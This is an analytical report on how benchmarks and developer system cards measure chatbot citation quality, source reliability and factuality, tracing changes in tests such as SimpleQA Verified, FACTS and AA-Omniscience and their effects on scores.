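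1. "Babies can start eating peanut at around six months. [1][2]" Page 1, from a hospital, gives this age. Page 2, a news story about the 2015 trial, does not.
2. "Starting early lowers the risk of allergy, but babies with severe eczema should see a doctor first. [2][3]" Page 2 supports the first half and page 3 supports the second.
3. "Whole nuts are a choking hazard." This has no citation.

The citations fully support two of the three statements, so recall is 2/3, or 67%. There are four citations, because page 2 appears twice. One fully supports its statement (F = 1), and two together fully support the second statement (P = 2), so precision is 3/4, or 75%. Liu and colleagues also calculate F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 × 0.75 × 0.67 ÷ (0.75 + 0.67), or about 71%.

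These scores measure only whether the cited sources support the answer's claims. They would not change if the chatbot replaced the hospital page with a snack company's blog that gave the same age, or if it wrote "three years" and cited the recommendation from 2000. If it deleted the warning about whole nuts, recall would rise to 100%, although the answer would be less safe.

Within those limits, the standard was demanding. Liu and colleagues had people grade answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat in early 2023. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These results suggest that the researchers did not set the standard to match what existing products could do.

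Liu and colleagues took the term "verifiability" from Wikipedia, whose policy they summarize as requiring sources to fully support each statement. The policy also requires sources to be reliable, but the paper's definition leaves this out. A reader familiar with Wikipedia could therefore mistake a high verifiability score for a sign of good sources. This narrower definition did not relax an earlier test of chatbots, however, because Wikipedia wrote its policy for human editors.

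ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues published in 2023, automated this kind of grading. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, summarizes its measure of citation quality as the degree to which the cited passages entail the claims. He adds that research on citations has treated support as the central problem of measurement. (Sielinski works for a company in the business of measuring how often chatbots cite a brand's website.)

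*Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares eight earlier datasets by the verdicts each allows. Four offered only "supported" or "not supported", two added "partially supported", and two distinguished passages that contradict a claim from passages that merely fail to back it. The paper's new dataset, CAQA, has four verdicts: supportive, partially supportive, contradictory and irrelevant. This is a stricter standard, since a grader can no longer lump a contradiction together with a missing detail. But ChatGPT wrote CAQA's "cited" passages from facts in a database, so they have no author or publisher by which a grader could judge their reliability.

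The comparison by Hu and colleagues also shows how a criterion can be overlooked even though no one has rejected it. One of the eight datasets is ExpertQA, for which Malaviya and colleagues asked specialists to evaluate answers to questions from their own fields. The specialists judged whether the sources were reliable and whether they supported the claims. The comparison lists ExpertQA only as a dataset with two verdicts on support. That was the relevant fact for a paper on support, but a reader who learned about the field from such tables would not know that anyone had rated the sources' reliability.

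### Longer reports and more citations

TREC returned to the subject in 2024 with a track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes an answer from documents it has looked up. Graders decided whether each cited passage gave full, partial or no support. The track also revived an older TREC measure of completeness. Dang and colleagues describe how an assessor lists the separate facts, or "nuggets", that a good answer should contain, marks the vital ones, and checks which nuggets appear in the answer. The documents again came from a fixed collection, and the graders did not rate their credibility.

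Benchmarks for "deep research" systems, which search at length and write long reports, let the models use the open web. DeepResearch Bench, which Du and colleagues published in 2025, pairs each statement in a report with the page it cites and has an LLM decide whether the page supports it. The benchmark then reports the share of citations that are supported and the average number of supported citations per report. It calls this part of the evaluation "Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness", but a supported statement counts the same whether it cites an anonymous blog or a medical journal. The average also rewards reports for having more supported citations.

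Onweller and colleagues' 2026 test also stopped short of reliability, though Seo and colleagues included a rough form of it that year.

### SourceBench

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) graded only the sources. It put 100 questions to 12 systems: eight language models, Google Search and three search tools built for AI. An LLM judge rated each of the 3,996 pages they cited or retrieved from 1 to 5 on eight metrics. Three concern the content: relevance to the question, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five are freshness, a clear owner, an accountable author, the authority of the website, and a readable layout. The content metrics have one and a half times the weight of the others in the total score, which is out of 100.

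GPT-5 came first with 89.1 and led on six of the eight metrics. Grok 4.1 Fast followed with 83.4, and Gensee, a search tool, came third with 81.8. Google Search was seventh with 79.9, and Tavily, another search tool, was last with 78.3. Yiying Zhang, the last of the paper's five authors, works at GenseeAI and the University of California, San Diego.

The choice of metrics helped Gensee, which scored highest for relevance to the question, but a relevant source may not be reliable. The three metrics closest to reliability rate owner, author and website authority. On the average of these three, GPT-5 still leads easily with 4.65 out of 5, but Gensee falls to eleventh with 4.01, and Tavily rises from last to eighth with 4.08. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that Gensee overlooks source authority, but they are less careful in a further experiment, from which they conclude that a good search tool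 can replace a model's reasoning. A DeepSeek model without reasoning scored 76.0 with Gensee, against 75.8 for a reasoning model with Tavily. But the reasoning model did worse with Gensee, the higher-ranked tool, scoring only 74.1.

GPT-5's lead is large enough to take seriously, but the ranking of the other models is doubtful. Only 3.5 points separate third place from last, and the results table gives no margins of error. The same question can also produce different citations each time it is asked. In one of Sielinski's samples of 200 queries about running gear, one website had 9.5% of the citations and another had 6.0%, but their margins of error overlapped.

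The judge's scores are also open to doubt. Two graduate students graded each of 45 pages, and the researchers used the same 45 pages both to choose examples for the judge's prompt and to measure its accuracy. They report that its scores stayed within 0.5 points of the human ones on every metric, but their table shows larger average errors for relevance (0.56), ownership (0.54) and freshness (0.91).

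SourceBench also doesn't measure whether the cited page supports the model's answer, as the other benchmarks do. Its judge receives the question and the page but not the answer. A chatbot could cite an excellent hospital page on peanut allergy for a claim that the page doesn't contain, and lose no points. Even the "factual accuracy" score depends heavily on a page's own sourcing. A page earns the top grade if it cites primary sources such as government or academic ones, while a plausible page without evidence gets a 3, even if everything on it is true.

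Jin and colleagues call SourceBench the first benchmark to evaluate the quality of web sources in AI answers. It may well be the first reusable test with source quality as its main result, but ExpertQA's specialists had already rated the sources of AI answers, WebGPT's labellers had instructions to prefer trustworthy sources, and TREC's assessors had graded the credibility of web pages for health questions since 2019. The SourceBench and TREC criteria both derive from the guidelines that Google gives to the people who rate its search results.

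### Whether reliability dropped out

The table lists what each test required. "Given" means the test's design ensured that the source existed, and "implied" means a citation to a missing page would fail the check for support.

| Year | Test | Existence | Support | Reliability | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | TREC question answering | Given | Yes, if strict | No | Partly; supported errors passed |
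| 2006 | TREC question answering | Given | Yes | No | Partly; later documents could overrule |
| 2019–2021 | TREC health track | Given | Not applicable | Yes | Yes, of the page |
| 2021 | WebGPT | Given | Yes | Yes, in the instructions | Judged through references |
| 2021 | AIS | Given | Yes | No | No |
| 2022 | LaMDA | Implied | Yes | Yes, in the definition | No |
| 2022 | GopherCite | Given | Yes | No | No |
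| 2022 | TREC health track | Given | Not applicable | Merged with usefulness | Yes, of the page |
| 2023 | Liu and colleagues | Implied | Yes | No | No |
| 2023 | ALCE | Given | Yes | No | Scored separately |
| 2023 | ExpertQA | Implied | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | TREC retrieval-augmented generation | Given | Yes | No | Partly, through nuggets |
| 2025 | DeepResearch Bench | Implied | Yes | No | No |
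| 2026 | Onweller and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2026 | SourceBench | Given | No | Yes | Partly, of the page |

Research benchmarks never had a standard requirement that sources be reliable. TREC's question-answering track began without one, as did the AIS test on which Liu and colleagues built. The clearest loss is in TREC's health track, where credibility went from a separate grade to one consideration among several. The other early examples, WebGPT and LaMDA, were systems with their own standards, and no public benchmark adopted their requirement that sources be trustworthy or authoritative. The common understanding of a well-sourced answer narrowed, even though individual tests mostly kept or tightened their own rules.

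The reasons on record are mostly practical. Nakano and colleagues found support easier to judge than truth, and trustworthiness hard to define. TREC's assessors ran out of time. Rashkin and colleagues considered source quality a separate measurement, and Liu and colleagues wanted readers to judge sources for themselves. None of them wrote that models were too bad at choosing sources for a stricter test to be useful. But Nakano and colleagues knew their model had this weakness, so later benchmark makers could have known they were leaving out something models did badly.

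The idea that readers can judge a source for themselves is the weakest of these reasons. It is true only if they open the links and can recognize a poor source. TREC set up its health track because people often can't, and it warned assessors in its 2021 instructions that searchers may find unreliable pages useful. A parent who asks a chatbot when babies can eat peanut may not know which websites give outdated advice.

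It is still reasonable to measure support separately, since a low score then has a clear meaning. But separate scores for support and reliability don't show how many citations are good in both respects. In Seo and colleagues' data, 69.4% of citations represented their source faithfully and 72.9% came from a suitable type of source. From these figures alone, the share that passed both checks could be anywhere from 42.3% to 69.4%. The actual share was 49.6%, which is known only because Seo and colleagues applied both checks to the same citations. A support score from DeepResearch Bench and a source score from SourceBench cannot be combined this way, because they describe different answers to different questions.

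## How factuality tests have been defined and revised

Graders decide whether an answer is true by comparing it with a reference. Factuality tests have used handwritten reference answers, Wikipedia, web search results, and facts on which two annotators agreed. Any of these can be wrong, outdated or incomplete, so the same answer can pass one test and fail another.

### The literal truth

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) counted a claim as true only if it "describes the literal truth about the real world". By this strict standard, "Libras have friendly personalities" is false because it is true only within astrology. They wrote 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. For each question, they listed true and false answers and a supporting source, and they graded the models' answers by hand.

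In TruthfulQA, an answer passed if it contained no false statement, so a model that always replied "No comment" would have scored 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether answers were informative. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% both truthfully and informatively. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

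Other researchers later changed what a TruthfulQA score meant, although the questions stayed the same. Lin and colleagues had included a multiple-choice version as an extra task, in which software calculates the probability the model assigns to each listed answer. According to *HalluLens*, most papers came to use multiple choice, often in a variant where the model passes if it gives the true answer the highest probability. *HalluLens* also tested one of Meta's Llama models by letting it answer in its own words, and concluded that multiple choice had marked the model wrong on more than 200 questions, about a quarter of the test, when it could have been right. A model may give a false option a higher probability because the option's tone is closer to its own. For those questions, multiple choice was harder to pass and a worse measure of truth.

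Some of the reference answers have also become outdated. One is that recreational cannabis is illegal everywhere in Asia. Thailand decriminalized the drug for a time after Lin and colleagues published the test, and an up-to-date model would have failed the question during that period.

### Long answers, one claim at a time

A longer answer can mix true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer is not very informative. FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, splits a model's biography of a person into small claims and checks each against Wikipedia. *HalluLens*, which borrows the method, gives the example of splitting a sentence about the Japanese empress's flag into three claims: the flag has a chrysanthemum design, it has a white background, and it is square. The FActScore is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, so a true claim that Wikipedia omits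 lowers the score.

That share measures precision, and a model can raise it by writing less. SAFE, released by Google DeepMind researchers in 2024, made the test harder for short, cautious answers by adding a measure of recall. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target number, capped at 100%. With a target of 32, an answer that makes four claims, all supported, has 100% precision but only 12.5% recall. Its combined score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 22%. An answer with 40 claims, 32 of them supported, has 80% precision, 100% recall and a combined score of 89%.

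SAFE also replaced Wikipedia with web search results. A search can confirm many true claims that Wikipedia lacks, but it can also return weak sources, such as a snack company's blog. *HalluLens* went back to Wikipedia in 2025 and deliberately left out web search. It judges hallucination against a model's training data and uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for that data. Min and colleagues had used Wikipedia as a record of the facts.

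### Short questions with one answer

OpenAI's SimpleQA tests only short answers. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, explained that short questions with a single answer make factuality "much more tractable". They acknowledged that it "remains an open research question" whether models that give accurate short answers also write accurate long ones.

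SimpleQA requires each question to have one indisputable answer that doesn't change over time, which excludes a lot of what people ask chatbots. A parent's question about when a baby can first eat peanut would fail, because the official advice has changed. SimpleQA would accept the question "In what year did the American Academy of Pediatrics recommend withholding peanut until age three?", but the answer, 2000, wouldn't help the parent.

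SimpleQA treats an answer as true if two people found it. One annotator wrote a question and an answer with a link, and another answered the question independently. Wei and colleagues kept the question if the answers matched and the links came from at least two websites. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and Fandom, which hosts wikis written by fans, was a source for 410. The researchers describe no check on how reliable the pages were. After another annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, the researchers estimated that about 3% of the test was faulty. In one case, reputable websites disagreed about when Richard Nixon retired from the naval reserve.

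An LLM judge marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the main score rewards some caution. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. For a model that attempts *a* of *n* questions and gets *c* right, this works out as

F = 2c ÷ (n + a)

One more guess adds 1 to *a* and, with probability *p*, adds 1 to *c*. On average, this raises the F-score, F, whenever *p* is greater than F/2. A model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right, whereas under plain accuracy it would gain from every guess.

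Wei and colleagues knew about this loophole and noted that a penalty for wrong answers would close it. With a penalty of 9 points, none of the models they tested would have scored above zero. But they considered the size of any penalty somewhat arbitrary and used the F-score in their results.

### SimpleQA Verified, step by step

In September 2025, Google researchers published *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a revision of OpenAI's test. They cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000 and reported the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each step, which shows how each change affected that model's score.

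| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 | |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 | Removes repetition, favors hard questions |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 | Removes repetition, favors hard questions |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 | Removes repetition, favors hard questions |
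| Remove questions whose publishers restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 | Narrows coverage |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 | Rebalances, favors hard questions |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 | Corrects errors |
| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 | Corrects errors |
| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 | Eases |
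| Remove easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6 | Hardens |

To deal with conflicting sources, Haas and colleagues corrected some reference answers and deleted questions that were ambiguous or whose sources could not be reconciled. This made the test easier, raising the score by 2.5 points, but only because models were no longer marked wrong for disagreeing with a faulty answer.

The acceptable ranges clearly made the grading more lenient. The set of questions stayed the same, so the rise of 1.9 points, or about 20 more correct answers, came from the grading alone. The original rule required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. Under the new rule, small counts must still match exactly, but most medium-sized quantities can be off by about 1% and very large ones by about 5%. This tolerance is often sensible. For example, the old judge failed a model that answered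 8,333 when the reference answer was 8,282 United Nations volunteers. But the ranges also apply to a question about the exact number of people who visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, where the reference answer is 2,111,578 and any number from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 now passes.

Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions because publishers had restricted AI companies' use of their pages, not because of errors or difficulty. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, what they may take. With a control called Google-Extended, for example, a publisher can keep its pages out of the training of future Gemini models. The removal covered every question with a reference page from a publisher that used such controls from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Haas and colleagues pointed out that facts this obscure may appear on only a few websites, so a company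 that respected the publisher's choice might have no way to teach its model the answer. That is a fair reason if the aim is to compare developers, but the removal makes the score less representative for users, who also need answers to questions whose sources block AI crawlers.

The researchers say that their corrections had made the test easier by the last step. To give developers a similar amount of room to improve as before, they removed 73 questions that the leading models all answered correctly. This lowered the score by 2.8 points, to within half a point of where it had started. A reader who saw only the two published scores, 55.1 and 55.6, could easily think that little had changed.

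Haas and colleagues also revised the judge's instructions, though the step-by-step scores don't isolate the effect. The judge now considers only the part of a response that directly answers the question, and ignores any other text that doesn't contradict the reference. A model can therefore pass by giving the right date, even if it adds invented details. Other changes are stricter. For example, if a model lists several candidate answers without settling on one, the judge counts the question as not attempted.

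Nothing suggests that the Google researchers revised the test to favor their own model. Gemini 2.5 Pro already ranked first, and the revision cut its lead over GPT-5 from 4.6 points to 3.3, though its lead over Claude Opus 4 grew from 22.8 points to 27.3.

### Choosing questions that models fail

Many of these tests are difficult partly because their questions were selected using models' mistakes. Lin and colleagues tried draft questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right. This left 437 questions, and they used what they had learned to write 380 more. For SimpleQA, annotators could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong.

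Most of those four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Toward the end, Wei and colleagues replaced one with an answer from the weaker GPT-3.5, to let in slightly easier questions and make the test more useful for measuring smaller models. This is a rare case in which test makers say they relaxed a requirement because some models were too weak for it. The change affected the choice of questions but left the definition of a correct answer the same.

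Low scores are hard to interpret when a test's questions were chosen because models get them wrong. SimpleQA's annotators looked for such questions, so a model that scores 40% on it is not wrong 60% of the time in ordinary use. This filtering can also be unfair to the models used to do it. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o as one of their three filter models, and it scored 3.5 points lower on the revised test than on the original. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost at least 4 points, perhaps because an older Claude model was also part of the filter.

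Faulty questions also tend to survive the filter. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong reference answer, and that a model answers 70% of the other 970 correctly. The filter keeps the 291 sound questions that the model fails. It also keeps all 30 faulty ones, since even a correct answer will not match the reference. This raises the share of faulty questions from 3% to 9%, so a perfect model could score only 91%. Someone needs to check the questions after the filter as well as before it.

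### The FACTS suite

In December 2025 Google released a set of four tests that together produce a single "FACTS Score". Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe it as a comprehensive benchmark for factuality, but the four parts define an accurate answer in quite different ways:

| Part | What the model has to work with | What counts as accurate | Gemini 3 Pro, December 2025 |
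|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Its training alone | The answer matches a short reference answer found in Wikipedia | 76.4% |
| Search | Its training and a search tool | The answer matches a short reference answer | 83.8% |
| Multimodal | An image and its training | The answer covers the essential facts and contradicts none | 46.1% |
| Grounding | A supplied document | The document supports every claim that needs support, and the answer addresses the request | 69.0% |

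Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average of these, 68.8%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1% and GPT-5 with 61.8%. Those scores are now a year old. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the Search part with 85.6% and the Parametric part with 78.9%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

For the Parametric part, Cheng and colleagues started from questions that many users had shown an interest in. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them using a search tool, and the researchers kept the questions whose answers Wikipedia supported. Five open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, then tried the questions without searching. Only questions that all five failed went on to human annotators, who checked the answers against the wider web. Checking the answers after this filtering guards against the build-up of faulty questions. Because the filtering relied on open-weight models,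 it used none of the company models in the main ranking, although one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had supplied the draft answers and later graded the responses.

Cheng and colleagues describe the facts in this part as "supported by a primary source". Historians and librarians use that term for first-hand evidence, such as a birth certificate or the report of a trial, and class encyclopedias as tertiary sources. The researchers may have meant "main source". They chose Wikipedia because all LLMs have probably trained on it, so a wrong answer is more likely to be a failure of recall. That is a good reason to use it in a test of memory, but it has little to do with how trustworthy Wikipedia is.

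The Grounding part counts toward the overall factuality score even though it doesn't measure whether claims are true. A model given the pediatricians' peanut recommendation from 2000 would pass by repeating its outdated advice and fail by giving the current advice. Cheng and colleagues distinguish being factual with respect to a document from being factual about the world, but the FACTS Score averages the two.

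The judges for this part became much stricter between its first version, in December 2024, and its second. The prompts given to the models stayed the same, but Google replaced the three judge models with two newer ones and slightly changed their instructions. To choose them, Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges with human verdicts on 320 responses. From their results it is possible to work out how many mistakes each judge made:

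| Judge | Ungrounded responses passed, of 68 | Grounded responses failed, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original instructions | 58 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new instructions | 35 | 42 |
| GPT-5, new instructions | 22 | 69 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the original judges, had passed almost every response. The new judges catch far more unsupported claims, but they also fail many good answers and agree with people less often overall. The researchers chose them using a measure that gives grounded and ungrounded responses equal weight. The best score was 83.6% when Google DeepMind (2024) launched the first version and 74.2% a year later. The models tested were different, so the stricter judges may not account for the whole drop.

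The suite's headline score is more lenient toward guessing than the F-score that Google had used for SimpleQA Verified three months earlier. Cheng and colleagues average the accuracy of the four parts, and write that, for the Parametric part, "guessing is the optimal strategy for standard accuracy". In their results, OpenAI's o3 got 57.0% of the Parametric questions right and declined to answer 1.9%, while GPT-5 got 55.7% right and declined 13.3%. Although o3 is more accurate by this measure, GPT-5 has the better F-score, 59.7 against 57.6. Cheng and colleagues report both measures. They say that a single number makes models easier to compare, but don't explain why they based it on accuracy.

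### Charging for wrong answers

A month before the FACTS suite, the testing company Artificial Analysis had gone the other way. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, cite the argument by Kalai and colleagues that most tests reward guessing, and subtract a point for every wrong answer:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

Partly correct answers and abstentions score zero. Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident, and a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated agent wrote them from authoritative sources, including official documentation, so the test requires reliable sources for its reference answers, but not for anything the tested model cites.

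Only three of 36 models scored above zero at launch, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly, 39% against 36%, but its index was about −10 because it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it did not get a question right. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth.

They also report a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. *independent ai testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, published by DeepLearning.AI, gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, but describes the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. Under that definition, the two figures could not both be true, because they add up to more than 100%. The model got about 40% of all the questions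 wrong, which is 88% of the 46% it did not answer correctly.

Models improved quickly on this test, so its makers made it harder. For version 1.1, in October 2026, they removed questions that had become too easy and cut the set to 3,000. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes the drop in most scores to this change, not to worse models, and compares old and new scores. Even on the harder set, Gemini 4 Carbon now leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. The best score has risen by almost 50 points in a year, while the penalty has stayed the same.

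The test also counts toward the company's broader Intelligence Index, but there Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. Despite the greater weight on accuracy, this does not encourage guessing. For a model with 50% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, a guess would raise the combined score only if it had more than a two-in-three chance of being right.

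The research group Epoch AI, which runs SimpleQA Verified itself and reports plain accuracy, has chosen to encourage guessing. According to the change log for Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, each question since August 27, 2026 has included an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test". Before that, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so their scores reflected their willingness to answer as well as their knowledge. With the new instruction, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The test is now a better measure of what models know, but it no longer shows whether they recognize what they don't know. Epoch AI announced and explained the change and retired the old scores.

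Two of Artificial Analysis' newer tests of professional work also differ in whether judges check the work against its sources. In AA-Briefcase, where models write business documents from thousands of files, the judge is told to check whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", not whether the cited files confirm the claims. The judge never receives those files, so it could hardly check the claims against them. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, became stricter in version 1.1. Judges now compare each document with its sources, and one material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, even if the work meets every other criterion.

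### Which way the revisions point

Most of the revisions make the tests harder. Test makers have repeatedly replaced easy questions with difficult ones, and the new judges for FACTS Grounding fail many responses that the old ones would have passed. The clearest example of a loosened grading rule, the acceptable ranges in SimpleQA Verified, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points, but the final filter lowered it by more than that.

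Factuality tests have not moved in a single direction on how they score guessing. SimpleQA's F-score discourages some wild guesses, the FACTS suite and Epoch AI's version of SimpleQA Verified reward any guess, and AA-Omniscience penalizes wrong ones. A cautious model will do relatively well on AA-Omniscience and badly on FACTS, and the difference may be due more to the scoring than to the model's factual knowledge.

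The best-known tests have come to cover a narrower range of questions. SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric use short questions with stable, undisputed answers, and FACTS Search excludes questions whose answers are likely to change within five years. These tests therefore leave out disputed subjects, changing advice and long explanations, where models probably make some of their most harmful mistakes. The stated reason is that such answers are difficult to grade, and Wei and colleagues put the limitation in their title. Adding harder questions of the same kind doesn't extend the tests to the missing subjects.

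The makers announced nearly all of these changes, usually with reasons and often with figures. Haas and colleagues went furthest by publishing a score for every step. The exceptions are smaller. Cheng and colleagues don't explain why their headline score uses accuracy, and papers moved to multiple choice in TruthfulQA one at a time, so there was no single revision to announce. But a leaderboard shows only the word "factuality" and a percentage. Readers have to look up how Google calculates the FACTS Score to learn that a quarter of it measures agreement with a supplied document.

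## What developers report about factuality when they release a model

A company that releases a model usually publishes a launch post with headline scores, along with a longer document about testing and safety called a system card or model card. Benchmark makers tend to explain their changes to a test, but a developer can report a different test in its next release without explaining why. Release documents therefore record which standards each developer chose for its own models, and when.

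### Which tests the companies chose

OpenAI's GPT-4 report of March 2023 used two main measures of factuality. The first was a set of internal questions in nine subjects, designed to trip models up. An answer counted as accurate if it agreed with a person's ideal response, and GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5. The second was the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Both were closed-book, meaning that GPT-4 answered from its training alone.

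The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 was more detailed. OpenAI ran SimpleQA, which has short questions, without web access. It ran two tests of long answers, LongFact and FActScore, with and without search, and checked answers to typical ChatGPT prompts with search on. OpenAI explained that ChatGPT searches by default but many apps built on its models don't. It used an LLM with web access to look for false claims in all the answers except those to SimpleQA. People who checked claims from the answers to ChatGPT prompts agreed with the LLM 75% of the time.

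The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, includes none of these tests. Its only measure uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI reports how often a model makes any error in its reply and how often it repeats the flagged one. Two OpenAI documents from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also list only flagged conversations under "Hallucinations".

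Anthropic has moved toward public tests. Its 2024 model card for Claude 3 relied on internal tests, including 100 obscure questions meant to draw wrong answers from earlier Claude models. By April 2026, its card for Claude Mythos Preview included Google's SimpleQA Verified and Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience, according to an outside summary, *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Anthropic also used ECLeKTic, a Google dataset built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of those questions wrong, 55.2% with "unsure", and about a third correctly. Readers can use these shares to compute a score with whatever penalty for wrong answers they prefer.

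Google mostly reports scores on tests its own researchers created. It used the original SimpleQA for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, then switched to SimpleQA Verified and the FACTS suite for Gemini 3 Pro that November. Google also reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the new tests, so readers could still compare the two models.

| Model and date | Questions | Search | Grader | What counts as true | Reliability of cited sources |
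|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Internal, nine subjects | No | Not stated | A person's ideal answer | Not scored |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | SimpleQA | Off | LLM | Short reference answer | Not scored |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | LongFact and FActScore | On and off | LLM with web access | What the grader can confirm | Not scored |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Typical ChatGPT prompts | On | LLM with web access | What the grader can confirm | Not scored |
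| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | SimpleQA Verified | Off | LLM | Short reference answer | Not scored |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | FACTS suite | On in one part of four | LLMs | Reference answers or a supplied document | Not scored |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience | Off, by the tests' design | LLM | Short reference answer | Not scored |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | ChatGPT conversations flagged by users | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

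### Four hallucination rates for one model

OpenAI published very different hallucination rates for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5:

- 40% on SimpleQA without search, counting wrong answers as a share of all questions
- 4.5% on typical ChatGPT prompts with search, counting false claims as a share of all claims
- 3.7% on FActScore without search, also counting claims
- 1.0% on FActScore with search

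On FActScore, turning on search removed almost three quarters of the errors. A developer that switched from running the test without search to running it with search could therefore report a much lower error rate for an unchanged model.

The choice of test also affects how much progress a new model seems to make. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking barely beat OpenAI's older model o3, with 55% correct against 54%, and 40% wrong against 46%. On ChatGPT prompts with search, OpenAI found that the share of false claims fell from 12.7% to 4.5%, and the share of answers with a major error from 22.0% to 4.8%. Both results can be right, because SimpleQA measures memory for obscure facts, while the ChatGPT prompts are closer to what most users experience.

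OpenAI also reported that gpt-5-thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per answer on those prompts, compared with 7.7 for o3. This let readers see that the new model hadn't cut its errors just by saying much less.

### The same name under different conditions

The error rates reported for GPT-5 Thinking changed within four months. The system card for GPT-5.2, in December 2025, also used prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations and an AI grader with web access. Aigazine reports that GPT-5 Thinking now had a false-claim rate of about 1.1% and major errors in 7.3% of answers. In August, the false-claim rate had been higher, at 4.5%, and the major-error rate lower, at 4.8%. Different prompts, a changed grader, longer answers or a newer version of the model could each have contributed. A reader who compared August's figures for GPT-5 with December's for GPT-5.2 would therefore misjudge the improvement.

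The reported improvement also depends on which older model the developer compares against. GPT-5.2 Thinking had a major error in 5.8% of answers. That is 34% below GPT-5.1's rate of 8.8%, but only 21% below GPT-5's, because GPT-5.1 had a higher rate than GPT-5, the model it replaced.

Health scores show a similar break, this time with stricter scoring. HealthBench grades medical answers against rubrics, and gpt-5-thinking scored 46.2% on its hard version in 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 36.6% a year later. By then, OpenAI had started to adjust scores for length, because longer answers have more chances to satisfy a rubric. On the hard version, the adjustment subtracts 3.92 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Astra's answers averaged 1,697 characters, so the adjustment raised its score from 34.2% and can't explain the gap. gpt-5-thinking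 may have gained points by writing longer answers, or OpenAI may have changed the grading in some other way.

The 2025 card also measured hallucinations on a set of difficult health conversations, with examples that at least two physicians had validated. On this set, gpt-5-thinking failed one eighth as often as o3. OpenAI left this measure out of the health section for Astra, though it kept the three broader HealthBench scores and added a newer one, HealthBench Professional.

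Anthropic also made its test of false premises harder when evaluating Mythos Preview, but kept the test's name. *Honesty & Hallucinations* warns against comparing the results with earlier ones.

### What flagged conversations can measure

A test built from flagged errors is difficult, and OpenAI warns that error rates on it are much higher than in ordinary use. The test is also closer to real use than SimpleQA is, because its questions come from people who wanted an answer.

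However, users can flag only the errors they notice. A parent will report a chatbot that invents a grandchild, but may follow its outdated advice about peanuts. The test therefore probably misses many of the errors that make source reliability important, which come from pages that look trustworthy but are wrong.

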